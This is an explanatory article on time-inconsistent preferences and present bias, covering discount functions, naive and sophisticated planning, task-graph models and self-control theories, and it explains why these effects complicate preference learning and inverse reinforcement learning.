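# Time-Inconsistent Preferences and Present Bias as a Problem for Preference Learners

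## How preferences reverse as a reward comes closer

Time-inconsistent preferences are preferences that change only because time has passed. A person decides on Sunday to go running on Monday, learns nothing new overnight, and on Monday would rather stay in. Economists often explain such changes by present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now. The subject developed in economics and psychology, but it also matters in machine learning, because many systems estimate what people want from their behavior, and someone with time-inconsistent preferences ranks the same options differently on different days.

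Suppose a task, such as an hour of exercise or a tax form, takes 6 units of effort on day 1 and yields a benefit worth 8 on day 2. The person gives full weight to anything that happens today and multiplies anything later by 0.7. On day 0, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so both are multiplied by 0.7. The task is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = +1.4, and the person plans to do it. On day 1, the effort counts in full, while the benefit is still a day away and counts for 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The task is now worth −6 + 5.6 = −0.4, and the person drops it.

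This is a preference reversal, a change in the ranking of two dated options (here, doing the task and skipping it) that happens only because they have gotten closer. Refusing to run because of an ankle twisted overnight would not count, since the circumstances would have changed and not just the date. Ericson and Laibson (2018) give the general condition in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the economics. Write β for the weight on the future, c for an immediate cost and b for a benefit that follows. The person plans the task and then abandons it whenever b > c > βb, which in the example is 8 > 6 > 5.6. So with a benefit of 8, the person carries out tasks that cost less than 5.6, plans but abandons tasks that cost between 5.6 and 8, and never plans tasks that cost more than 8.

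By the same arithmetic, people overdo things that are pleasant first and painful later. A treat that brings 6 units of pleasure today and 8 units of pain tomorrow looks like a bad idea the day before (−1.4) and a good one on the day (+0.4). The effect depends on when the pleasure and the pain arrive, which can differ between people. Ericson and Laibson point out that the model predicts that someone who greatly enjoys the physical sensation of exercise will exercise too much.

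### Three discount functions

A discount function, D(t), gives the weight a person now puts on a benefit or cost that arrives after a delay t. Three forms recur in the literature.

| Discounting | Weight at delay t | 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γ^t | **100** against 99 | **4.24** against 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day | 1/(1 + kt) | **100** against 55 | 3.23 against **3.44** |
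| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 1 if t = 0, otherwise βδ^t | **100** against 77 | 70 against **77** |

The exponential discounter in the table is impatient but takes the 100 both times, so impatience alone does not produce reversals. Each extra day of delay cuts a reward's weight by 10%, so the choice between two rewards a day apart is the same however far away they are. An exponential discounter with γ above 10/11, about 0.91, would wait for the 110 in both cases.

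With the hyperbolic function the first day of delay halves a reward, but the thirty-first takes off only about 3 per cent of what is left. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example with dollar amounts: the person takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow, prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30, and then switches as the month runs out. The switch comes when the smaller reward is nine days away, since 100/10 and 110/11 are both 10. (A k of 1 per day is far too steep to describe anyone's attitude to a month's wait. It keeps the sums easy.)

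The quasi-hyperbolic function applies the factor β to rewards on every future day but not to rewards today, so this person prefers the 110 until the day the 100 becomes available, then switches to the 100. The running task uses this function with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Laibson and two co-authors also estimated β at 0.70 when they fitted the model to household saving and borrowing. In all three cases, people discount enjoyment or effort, not cash. Someone who can borrow and save freely has reasons to take or refuse a dated payment that are unrelated to when they will enjoy spending it, so the 100 and the 110 are best read as amounts of enjoyment.

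Such reversals occur in animals as well as people. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons two keys to peck. One key brought two seconds' access to food after a delay, and the other brought four seconds' access after a delay four seconds longer. When the shorter delay was close to zero, all six birds chose the smaller, earlier meal. When the experimenters lengthened both delays by the same amount, all six switched to the larger, later one. When they shortened the delays again, four birds returned to the smaller meal but two stayed with the larger one, which no fixed discount function would predict. Pigeons also put off work. Mazur (1996), in *Procrastination by pigeons*, found that birds chose a larger work requirement over a smaller one because it came later, in some cases when it was at least four times as large.

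*Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) collects several experiments on people. In one, subjects chose from 24 films, and 66 per cent picked something lowbrow for the same evening, compared with 29 per cent for the second Wednesday ahead. In another, 60 per cent of very thirsty subjects chose juice immediately over twice as much juice five minutes later, but only 30 per cent chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by twenty minutes. The juice experiment is cleaner because people choosing a film know how tired they are tonight but can't know how tired they will be on a Wednesday two weeks away. Even in the juice experiment, the shift was about three people in ten, and many of the others may have kept the same ranking throughout.

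### Strotz's result

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz showed that among discount functions that depend on delay alone, only exponential ones never lead a person to abandon a plan.

If a person's rankings never change as dates approach, the person must discount exponentially. To see why, suppose the person is exactly indifferent between a reward x that is t days away and a larger reward y one day after it: D(t)·x = D(t+1)·y. The person must also be indifferent at every other distance, because if they came to favour one of the rewards, a slight change in its size would create a reversal. So D(t+1)/D(t) equals x/y for every t. Writing γ for that constant ratio and starting from D(0) = 1, the later weights must be γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which is exponential discounting. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*,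 prove the result in discrete time by much the same route. Strotz worked in continuous time, comparing the best consumption plan as of one date with the best plan as of a later one. He also explained in words that, for an exponential discounter, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957, so a decision made in 1956 about how to divide spending between those two years still looks right in 1957.

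The condition that weights depend on delay alone matters because weights can also depend on the date itself. In Strotz's example, a person may care more about a glass of champagne on September 26 because the date is near, or because it is their birthday. A weight attached to the birthday stays the same as the day approaches, so it causes no inconsistency, however much it differs from the weights on other days. Lattimore and Hutter show that a decision-maker is time-consistent exactly when the weights they use later are proportional to the weights they used at the start, over the remaining dates. For example, someone who cares equally about every day until a fixed final date, and not at all about anything after it, is time-consistent without discounting exponentially.

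Someone who always cares about only the next two steps has time-inconsistent preferences. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of such an agent. It can collect a payout at any step, and the payout grows a little with each step of waiting. At every step, the agent sees that the next payout is larger and plans to collect it then. One step later it reasons the same way, so it waits forever and collects nothing.

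### Temporal selves

The exponential model, which came from Frank Ramsey (1928) and Paul Samuelson (1937), was already standard when Strotz wrote. Strotz suspected that most people overvalue the near future, but he proposed no particular formula for it. Phelps and Pollak introduced one in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), a study of how much each generation cares about later ones. Their β measured the gap between a generation's concern for itself and its concern for all its successors. Meanwhile, psychologists, notably George Ainslie, were finding that roughly hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of animals and then of people. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson combined the two lines of work by applying Phelps and Pollak's function within a single person's life. He called the function quasi-hyperbolic because it imitates the steep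 early drop of a hyperbola while keeping most of the mathematical convenience of the exponential.

When the function is applied to one person instead of a series of generations, it is natural to describe that person as many selves, as Strotz had done earlier when he called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". Laibson models a consumer as a series of temporal selves, each in control for one period and each with its own ranking of what should happen next. In the running example, the day-0 self values the task at +1.4 and the day-1 self values it at −0.4. Economists often add the standpoint of a long-run self, which discounts by δ alone and gives the present no extra weight. This self values the task at 8 − 6 = 2.

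The day-0 self comes close to the long-run self, although the long-run self is not the person at any particular moment. Everything the day-0 self ranks lies in the future, so multiplying all the values by the same β cannot change their order. This holds for the quasi-hyperbolic form but not for the hyperbola in the 100-or-110 example. There, a person planning twenty days ahead already disagrees with the same person planning five days ahead, and neither plan obviously represents the person's long-run preferences. The word "bias" also implies that the day-1 self is the one in error. Ericson and Laibson avoid it for that reason when they discuss the whole family of such models, and write "present-focused" instead.

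What the person ends up doing also depends on whether, on day 0, they foresee the reversal. Economists call people who foresee it "sophisticated" and those who don't "naive".

### Learning what someone wants from what they do

A preference learner is a system that uses a person's choices, ratings or other behaviour to estimate what they want. Evans and colleagues give the example of a social networking site that chooses which stories and advertisements to show people based on their past behaviour. The learner records its estimate as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for the person.

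In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system works out how to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that start from behaviour and infer a reward function that could have produced it. This requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that most IRL work assumes exponential discounting. IRL work also commonly assumes that people choose the best option apart from random slips.

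Skalse and Abate use a gym membership to show how reversals can mislead a preference learner. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore buys the membership and then doesn't exercise. A learner that assumes exponential discounting can't explain this behavior well. It can treat the purchase as a mistake or infer that the person likes buying gym memberships.

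A wrong reward function that yields the right behaviour is good enough if the aim is only to imitate or predict a person, but not if the aim is to find out what they want and help them get it. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke each day and still be wrong about what they value.

In the running task, a single refusal reveals little about a person's preferences. Suppose the learner knows that the effort is worth −6 to the person and sees them decline on day 1. If δ is 1, a deliberate refusal establishes only that β times the benefit is less than 6. The person in the example has a benefit of 8 and a β of 0.7, which multiply to 5.6. Someone with no present bias who values the result at 5.6 would also refuse. On day 1 the task is worth −0.4 to both people, so they would accept by mistake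 equally often, and observing more refusals of the same kind would not distinguish them. Yet the first person might be glad of a reminder or a deadline, while the second would like the learner to stop bringing the task up.

The two people differ on day 0, when the first signs up for the task and the second does not. A learner that observes only what people do in the moment misses this difference. If it also has the sign-up records, it can tell the two people apart, but its data then show that the first person both planned to do the task and refused to do it, and it still has to decide which of these its reward function should represent.

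## How a person plans when their preferences will change

A discount function gives a person's ranking of outcomes at each moment, but it doesn't determine what they will do, because the best action today often depends on what they will do tomorrow. Someone deciding whether to pay for a gym membership has to predict whether they will go, and two people with the same tastes and the same discount function can behave differently because they make that prediction differently.

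Skalse and Abate define three ways of planning and give a gym example in which each leads to different behavior. The rewards are −1, −16 and 30, weighted by d(t) = 1/(1+t). At the start, the full plan is worth +1, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −1. Going home is worth 0 at either point.

A *resolute* planner keeps measuring delays from the start. After n steps, they give a reward another u steps away the weight d(n+u). At the gym, the planner still counts the exercise as −8 and the benefit as 10, so they exercise.

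A *naive* planner makes a new plan at every step. They work out the best plan from that point on, giving weight d(u) to a reward u steps away, and take its first action, assuming they will follow the rest. For example, they buy a gym membership expecting to exercise, but replan when they get to the gym and go home.

A *sophisticated* planner also uses the weights d(u), but picks the action that is best given what they will actually do afterwards. They know they would go home from the gym, so buying is worth −1 and they don't buy.

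| Planner | Expects to exercise? | What happens | Rewards added up without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Yes | Buys, exercises, benefits | 13 |
| Naive | Yes | Buys, goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | No | Goes home without buying | 0 |

All three planners act the same way if they discount exponentially. Otherwise, a learner has to make some assumption about which kind of planner it is observing, because people with the same preferences can act differently. For example, a person who never joins a gym may value being fit as much as one who goes every week.

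The definition of a resolute planner doesn't explain how someone manages to exercise when they would rather go home. It also makes their behaviour depend on when they made the plan. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person chooses between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later. If they plan at the moment of choice, they compare 2 with 3/2 and take the 2. If they planned two steps earlier, they compared 2/3 with 3/4 and wait for the 3. An observer who sees only the choice would see the same person act differently in the same situation. Naive and sophisticated planners don't need to track elapsed time in this way.

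### A game between selves

Economists treat sophisticated planning as a game in which the players are the person's temporal selves. The solution method is backward induction: find what the last self would do, then what the one before it would do knowing that, and so on back to the present. In the gym example the self at the gym goes home, so the self at the start compares −1 with 0. Skalse and Abate use the same procedure to prove that a sophisticated policy exists for any discount function, provided there is a limit on the number of steps. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.)

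There can be more than one sophisticated policy. Suppose a person can stop now and collect 0.5, or continue and then choose between 1 immediately and 2 a step later. With the same hyperbolic weights, the later self is indifferent, since 2/2 = 1, but the earlier self values the two options at 1/2 and 2/3. If the later self would wait for the 2, the earlier self should continue. If the later self would take the 1, continuing is worth 1/2, the same as stopping, so stopping is also acceptable. Both policies are sophisticated, but the first is worth 2/3 to the earlier self and the second is worth 1/2.

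Now suppose the person tosses a fair coin at each of the two choices. Continuing is then worth 7/12, which is more than stopping, but they still stop half the time. So a mixture of two sophisticated policies may not be sophisticated. Skalse and Abate get a unique prediction by assuming that people split evenly between actions they consider equally good. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a learner that infers rewards from behaviour needs some rule for handling them.

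Without a limit on the number of steps, a sophisticated person may even have to randomise. Suppose someone can either start a long wait for a reward of 100, which is worth 100/30, or about 3.3, at the outset, or take a treat worth 1 and, with 99 per cent probability, face the same choice again two steps later. If they expect to start the wait next time, taking the treat first is worth about 4.1, so they should take it. If they expect to take the treat every time, the whole series is worth only about 3.0, so they should start the wait now. They therefore can't correctly expect themselves to follow either "always take the treat" or "always start the wait".

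### When foresight helps and when it hurts

The naive planner does worst at the gym, but foresight does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show in *Doing It Now or Later* that whether it does depends on whether the cost or the pleasure comes first. In their model, a person has to do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods. In each period they can do it or wait, and they cannot commit to a later date. There is no long-run discounting (δ = 1), and in the examples below β is 1/2.

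A cinema shows one film on each of four successive Saturdays, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a person, in that order. In one version, the person has to miss one of the films to write a report. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week they write it. In the other version, the person has only one ticket and must choose which film to see.

| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
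|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report | Week 1, missing the 3 | Week 4, missing the 13 | Week 2, missing the 5 |
| Uses the ticket | Week 4, seeing the 13 | Week 3, seeing the 8 | Week 1, seeing the 3 |

The naive person puts off the report in week 1 because missing next week's film, worth 5, counts as only 2.5 today, less than the 3 that this week's film is worth. They put it off again in weeks 2 and 3 for the same reason. The sophisticated person can see in week 2 that waiting would mean missing the film worth 13, which counts as 6.5, so they miss the film worth 5 instead. In week 1 they know they will write the report in week 2, so they see the first film. They are still present-biased and still procrastinate by a week.

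With the ticket, foresight leaves a person worse off. In week 3, anyone with this β would take the film worth 8, because the 13 a week later counts as only 6.5. The sophisticated person in week 2 therefore expects to get the 8 by waiting, which counts as 4, and prefers the 5. In week 1 they expect only the 5, which counts as 2.5, so they use the ticket on the worst film. The naive person waits until week 3 and gets the 8, because they wrongly believe they will wait for the best film.

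O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this model, compared with someone without present bias, naive people never do a task with immediate costs earlier and never take an immediate pleasure later. Sophisticated people never act later than naive people, because they expect less from waiting. This can make them act too early even when the cost is immediate. Suppose a paper would be worth 12 if written on Friday, or 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, and the sports broadcasts missed on those three days would be worth 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best, with a net gain of 10. But a sophisticated person with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday.

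Even a small bias can cause a large loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin cap every reward and cost at some amount X, so a person who acts at the wrong time can lose at most 2X in long-run terms. When costs are immediate, a naive person can lose nearly 2X however mild the bias, given enough periods in which to procrastinate, while a sophisticated person's loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. When rewards are immediate, the sophisticated person can lose nearly 2X however mild the bias, and the naive person's loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.

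There are two reasons not to take the second result too literally. It relies on a long chain of reasoning back from the final period, and O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's later behaviour might weaken it. It also depends on the person having only one thing to do. Suppose there are three weeks, with films worth 6, 11 and 21, and the person has two tickets. The sophisticated person skips the first film, because using a ticket then would leave them with one in week 2, which they would use on the film worth 11. They then see the films worth 11 and 21. The naive person sees the films worth 6 and 11.

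Both kinds of planner can make choices that no time-consistent person would make. Suppose a task has a delayed reward of 1, 8 or 0 and an immediate cost of 0, 5 or 1 if done in period 1, 2 or 3, respectively. With β = 1/2, a naive person passes up the costless reward in period 1 because they expect to do the task in period 2. In period 2 they postpone it again, so they do it in period 3, at a cost of 1 and with no reward.

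### Partial naivety

People may know that they procrastinate but underestimate how much. Economists describe this with a second parameter, β̂, the present bias that a person expects their later selves to have. The person weighs today's options using their true β, but predicts that their later selves will choose like sophisticated planners with a bias of β̂. A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1.

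In the running example, a task takes 6 units of effort on day 1 and brings a benefit of 8 on day 2. A person expects to follow through if 8β̂ ≥ 6, or β̂ ≥ 0.75. Suppose the true β is 0.7 and signing up on day 0 takes some effort. With β̂ = 0.76, the person would put up to 1.4 units of effort into signing up and then not do the task. With β̂ = 0.74, they would not sign up. A small error in β̂ can therefore have a large effect in some situations, though it makes no difference in others.

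*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows how an extra option can cause a partially naive person to procrastinate. Someone who would have completed a good project may drop it for a better one that they plan to do but never start. They may also procrastinate more on important goals than unimportant ones.

A later review by O'Donoghue and Rabin, *Present Bias* (2015), reports growing evidence that models with at least some naivety explain behaviour better. For example, a person who predicts hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow is hard to describe as sophisticated. People do not always learn from such errors. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper points out that people often know they are too optimistic about finishing projects and are still too optimistic about the current one. The degree of naivety is harder to measure because it requires choices that reveal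 what people predict about their own behaviour, and the 2015 review found few clean data of that kind.

### Walking through a task graph

Each example so far needs its own model. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) puts such problems in a common form. A project is a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose directed edges are steps, each with a cost. The person starts at node s and has to reach the goal, t. At each node, they compare every route to t, counting the next step at full cost and all later steps at β times their cost, and choose the route with the lowest total. They take one step along it and then calculate again. This person is a naive planner with δ = 1.

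One of their graphs has three routes. With β = 1/2, they look like this from the start:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Perceived total at s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| s–c–d–t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| s–c–e–t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The person sets out for c, intending to go on to d. At c, the remaining cost looks like 8 + 4 = 12 through d and 2 + 8 = 10 through e, so they switch to e. Their total cost is 26, the highest of the three.

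The waste can be far greater. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort of finishing grows by a factor μ each day, with μ a little below 1/β. Finishing tomorrow always looks easier than finishing today, because βμ is less than 1. The person therefore waits until the last possible day, and after n days finishing takes μⁿ times the original effort. If β is 0.7 and μ is 1.4, ten days of waiting multiplies the effort by about 29. Kleinberg and Oren also prove a partial converse. Any large graph in which the waste grows exponentially with the number of nodes must contain a big structure of this kind, a long series of postponements with a path to the goal from each one. Few real chores become 40 per cent harder every day, so the exponential growth is best read as a worst case.

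Sophisticated planners are much safer, because *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proves that their total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible, which is at most about 43 per cent extra when β is 0.7. The proof works back from the goal, assuming at each node that the bound holds at every later one. It scores each move as the next step's cost divided by β, plus the total cost the person will go on to incur. This score ranks the moves as the person does. The first step of the lowest-cost route scores at most 1/β times that route's total cost. The person's chosen move scores no higher, and their total cost is no more than its score.

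The guarantee disappears if a person underestimates their present bias at all (β̂ > β), and the worst case is exponential again, as it is for a fully naive person. People who overestimate their bias keep a guarantee of 1/β̂. These bounds cover the worst case over all graphs, and on some graphs a naive person does better than a sophisticated one. When the edges carry rewards instead of costs, naive planners have the advantage, as they did with the cinema ticket. They always collect at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while sophisticated planners may collect an exponentially small fraction of it.

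### Why removing options can help

In a second version of the model, there is a reward r at the goal, and the person quits when the perceived cost of every remaining route is above βr. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who has to complete two projects in a three-week course. Her cost for a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does two, and the reward for finishing the course is 16. In week 1 she plans to do one project in each of the other two weeks. In week 2, the perceived cost is 4 + 2 = 6 if she does a project now and 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 if she leaves both to week 3, so she leaves them. In week 3 she faces a cost of 9 for a reward that she values at 8, and she drops the course. She finishes if the instructor requires the first project by the end of week 2, whereas a time-consistent student could never gain from losing an option.

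Splitting a task into steps can also help people finish it. Kleinberg and Oren work out the best way to split a task of cost c and reward r into k steps when β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a population. With the best split, the share of people who finish is (1 − c/r)^(1/k). For a cost of 6 and a reward of 8, that is 25 per cent with one step, 50 per cent with two and about 71 per cent with four. The best two-step version puts 2 units of effort first and 4 second. The person in the running example, with β = 0.7, would complete both steps. The percentages are only illustrative, because the even spread of β is assumed for convenience.

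Sometimes a naive person reaches the goal only because the graph contains a route they will never finish. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin expecting to become a concert player, finds the serious training too demanding, and gets lasting pleasure from playing as an amateur. Without that false hope, they would not have started. Sophisticated people don't need such a route, because if any version of the graph gets them to the goal, the route they take would get them there even if it were the only one.

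A larger reward can deter a sophisticated person from starting a project. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the next step feels twice as hard as it is, while later steps and the reward count at their actual value. The first step takes 3 units of effort and leads to a fork, where the person can finish with 3 more units or rest and finish later with 5. If the reward is 9, they know they wouldn't finish later, because the 5 units would then feel like 10. They would therefore finish at the fork, so at the start the whole project feels like 6 + 3 = 9, which is just acceptable. If the reward is 10, they know they would rest at the fork, where 5 units later feels easier than 3 now, and then finish. The project now feels like 6 + 5 = 11 at the start, so they don't begin. They become willing to start again when the reward reaches 11.

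### Guiding someone through chosen tasks

An instructor or manager may want someone to reach the goal and also complete particular tasks along the way. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) poses this as a problem for a principal who can change the graph and knows how the person will react. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), Belova, Dementiev and colleagues look for the fewest steps the principal must add or delete.

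In their example, a team leader wants an engineer to do a proper evaluation before releasing a product. The engineer, with β = 1/2, is heading for a shortcut that skips the evaluation and takes 22 units of effort in total. If the leader removes the shortcut, the engineer switches to another route that also skips the evaluation. So the leader adds a low-effort link from that route to the evaluation. The engineer starts on the second route, prefers the new link when they reach it, and does the evaluation, for a total effort of 31 instead of 22. The leader gets the evaluation done by using the engineer's bias.

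Belova and colleagues prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard even on graphs that are close to being trees, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. For any fixed number of stages, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of stages, and they give strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid such growth. The problem becomes manageable when the graph is close to a tree and the routes to the goal also have only a few different total costs. These results assume that the principal already knows β, the reward, and the cost of every step.

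## Planner–doer, temptation and multiple-selves models

The person in the running example skips the task on day 1 without a struggle. In every model so far, the self in control does what it ranks highest, and the only conflict is between selves at different times. But people also feel torn within a single moment, and sometimes they resist a temptation with effort. Economists have several models of this struggle, which differ in who decides and what makes resisting hard.

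### A planner and a doer

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977; journal version 1981) divides a person into a farsighted planner, who cares about lifetime utility, and a myopic doer, who cares only about the present. Thaler, writing for Chicago Booth, traces the idea to a dinner party where he took away a bowl of cashews and his guests were glad, although they could have stopped eating at any time.

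The doer is the one who acts. Left alone, it would refuse the running task whatever the benefit, because it considers only the 6 units of effort now. The planner can change this by exerting willpower, which is unpleasant, or by imposing rules that leave the doer less discretion, such as never shopping while hungry. Shefrin and Thaler compare the two to the owner and the manager of a firm, who also want different things and use similar methods to manage the conflict.

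The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in *Richard H. Thaler*, its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, points out two differences between the planner–doer model and Strotz's account. The planner and the doer exist at the same time, whereas Strotz's selves succeed one another. The degree of self-control is also an outcome of the model, because it depends on how well a particular planner can control the doer, whereas a discount function is fixed in advance.

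The model predicts that a compulsory pension will raise a person's total saving, because saving through it takes no willpower. Someone with a stable savings target would save less elsewhere to compensate. The Academy cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues that supports the prediction, although people who ignore their pension would also not cut their other saving.

### Paying to change what one wants

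Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, give a more exact account of willpower and apply it beyond saving. In each period, a long-run self moves first and can alter the short-run self's preferences, at a cost in utility. The short-run self then acts on the altered preferences. The two selves value the current period's outcomes in the same way, but the short-run self ignores the future. In the simplest version, the cost of getting the short-run self to choose x is

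γ × (today's utility from the best available option − today's utility from x).

The long-run self can induce any action by incurring this cost, so the game between the selves reduces to a single decision problem. In the running task, doing the work gives 6 units less utility today than skipping it, so the self-control cost is 6γ. The task is worth 8 − 6 − 6γ, and the person does it if γ is at most 1/3. If γ = 0.2, the task is worth 0.8 and they do it, but if γ = 0.5, it is worth −1 and they skip it.

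A quasi-hyperbolic person with β = 1/(1 + γ) makes the same choices on day 1. A γ of 1/3 corresponds to the β of 0.75 that a person needs to complete the task.

Avoiding a temptation is often easier than resisting it. Fudenberg and Levine describe a person who decides at a bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. The bank has nothing to tempt the short-run self, so the long-run self can limit the evening's spending without effort. If the person then receives a small unexpected sum, they spend all of it if it arrives at the nightclub but save most of it if it arrives in their bank account. An observer who saw the person in only one of these places would misjudge the person's patience.

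Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, acknowledge that making the short-run self completely short-sighted causes predictions to change too much when the modeller inserts periods in which nothing happens. For example, an idle minute between choosing and acting would put the effort in the future and remove the temptation entirely. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks at least a little way ahead.

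### The uneaten cake

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without separate selves. They start from a person's preferences over menus, meaning sets of options from which the person will choose later. Someone who prefers a vegetarian dish in the morning, but expects to crave a hamburger at lunchtime, may pick a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Gul and Pesendorfer show that if preferences over menus satisfy four axioms, the value of a menu A has the form

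U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y both range over the options in A. The function u ranks options when the person is certain to get just one of them, and v measures how tempting each option is. The person chooses the x that maximises u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between v for the most tempting option and v for the chosen one.

Suppose a person prefers fruit to cake, with u(fruit) = 10 and u(cake) = 6. Fruit is not tempting, so v(fruit) = 0. The value of a menu offering both depends on how tempting the cake is.

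| v(cake) | u + v for fruit | u + v for cake | Eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Fruit | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | Fruit | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | Cake | 11 − 5 = 6 |

A menu with only fruit is worth 10. In the middle row, the person eats fruit but is 3 units worse off than if the menu had no cake, because resisting the cake took effort. They would give up as many as 3 units to have the cake taken off the menu. Someone watching them eat could not distinguish this row from the one above it.

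This person is time-consistent. In the bottom row, they value fruit from the fruit-only menu at 10, cake from the full menu at 6, and fruit from the full menu at 5, and this ranking is the same in the morning and at lunch. In the morning they can still get the fruit-only menu, so they choose it. If they end up with the full menu anyway, they eat the cake. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, explain preference reversals the same way. A person who makes a binding choice in advance between an earlier and a later reward never has to resist the earlier one.

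A wish to restrict one's own choices does not prove time inconsistency, or even temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) discusses people who prefer small menus because they expect to regret not picking something else, or to be criticized for it. In *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026), a shopper gains from fixing a budget for each category of goods in advance because sellers with market power then charge less. These possibilities make the field evidence on commitment devices harder to interpret.

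Set betweenness is the most contested of the four axioms. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. In effect, only the most tempting option matters, so a biscuit does no further harm once there is a more tempting cake. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might add up, or that a person might not know in advance what will tempt them. Someone who can cope with cake or crisps, but finds the two together worse than either alone, violates the axiom. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the axiom is too restrictive for a general theory of temptation.

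### Where the predictions differ

The simplest dual-self model is the special case of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula in which v is γ times today's utility. In general, v can be any ranking, so an option can be tempting even if it isn't especially enjoyable.

Both models predict that people may want commitment even when it would not change what they do, which quasi-hyperbolic discounting does not predict. In the running example, the person with γ = 0.2 does the task for a net gain of 0.8. If, the day before, they could remove the option to skip it, they would avoid the cost of self-control and gain the full 2, so commitment is worth 1.2 to them. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person with the matching β, about 0.83, also does the task on day 1, but has no use for commitment because it would not change their behavior.

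Gul and Pesendorfer apply this reasoning to a pension scheme that takes some of a person's income when they are young and returns it later without interest. Suppose the person would still choose to save something on top. The scheme's only effect on a quasi-hyperbolic person is then the lost interest. Someone who finds it hard to resist spending may gain from it, because they have less money to be tempted with, even though the two people spend the same amounts in each period. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person cuts their other saving by almost exactly the amount of the pension as interest rates approach zero, whereas Shefrin and Thaler's model predicts that total saving rises.

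The models also make different predictions about investments. A quasi-hyperbolic person who holds any easily sold assets can undo the commitment that an illiquid asset provides, so they won't pay extra for an illiquid asset. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, quasi-hyperbolic people hold either liquid or illiquid assets but not both, while people with costly self-control hold a mixture. Gul and Pesendorfer count it in favour of their model that most homeowners have bank accounts, but this is weak evidence because people also buy houses to live in.

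### Bargaining with one's later selves

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, explains self-control without a planner or a long-run self. A person's successive selves are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each would like to give in today and have the later selves hold out. But a person who treats today's choice as a test case for how they will behave in future has more to lose by giving in. Ainslie calls the lines people draw between cooperating and defecting "personal rules".

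Suppose the running task comes up every day, with β = 0.7. As before, the present self values today's task at −0.4 and each future one at +1.4. If today's choice has no effect on later ones, the person skips the task every day. If skipping today means skipping tomorrow as well, doing the task today is worth −0.4 + 1.4 = +1.0. With ten later days at stake, doing the task today is worthwhile even if a lapse would lower the chance of doing it on each of those days by only three percentage points.

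This is one explanation of how the resolute planner at the gym manages to exercise, and it also explains why people argue with themselves about exceptions. The present self would most like to skip today and start tomorrow, so it has a reason to look for some feature of today that keeps skipping from setting a precedent. A rule such as "never" leaves less room for this than "not too often".

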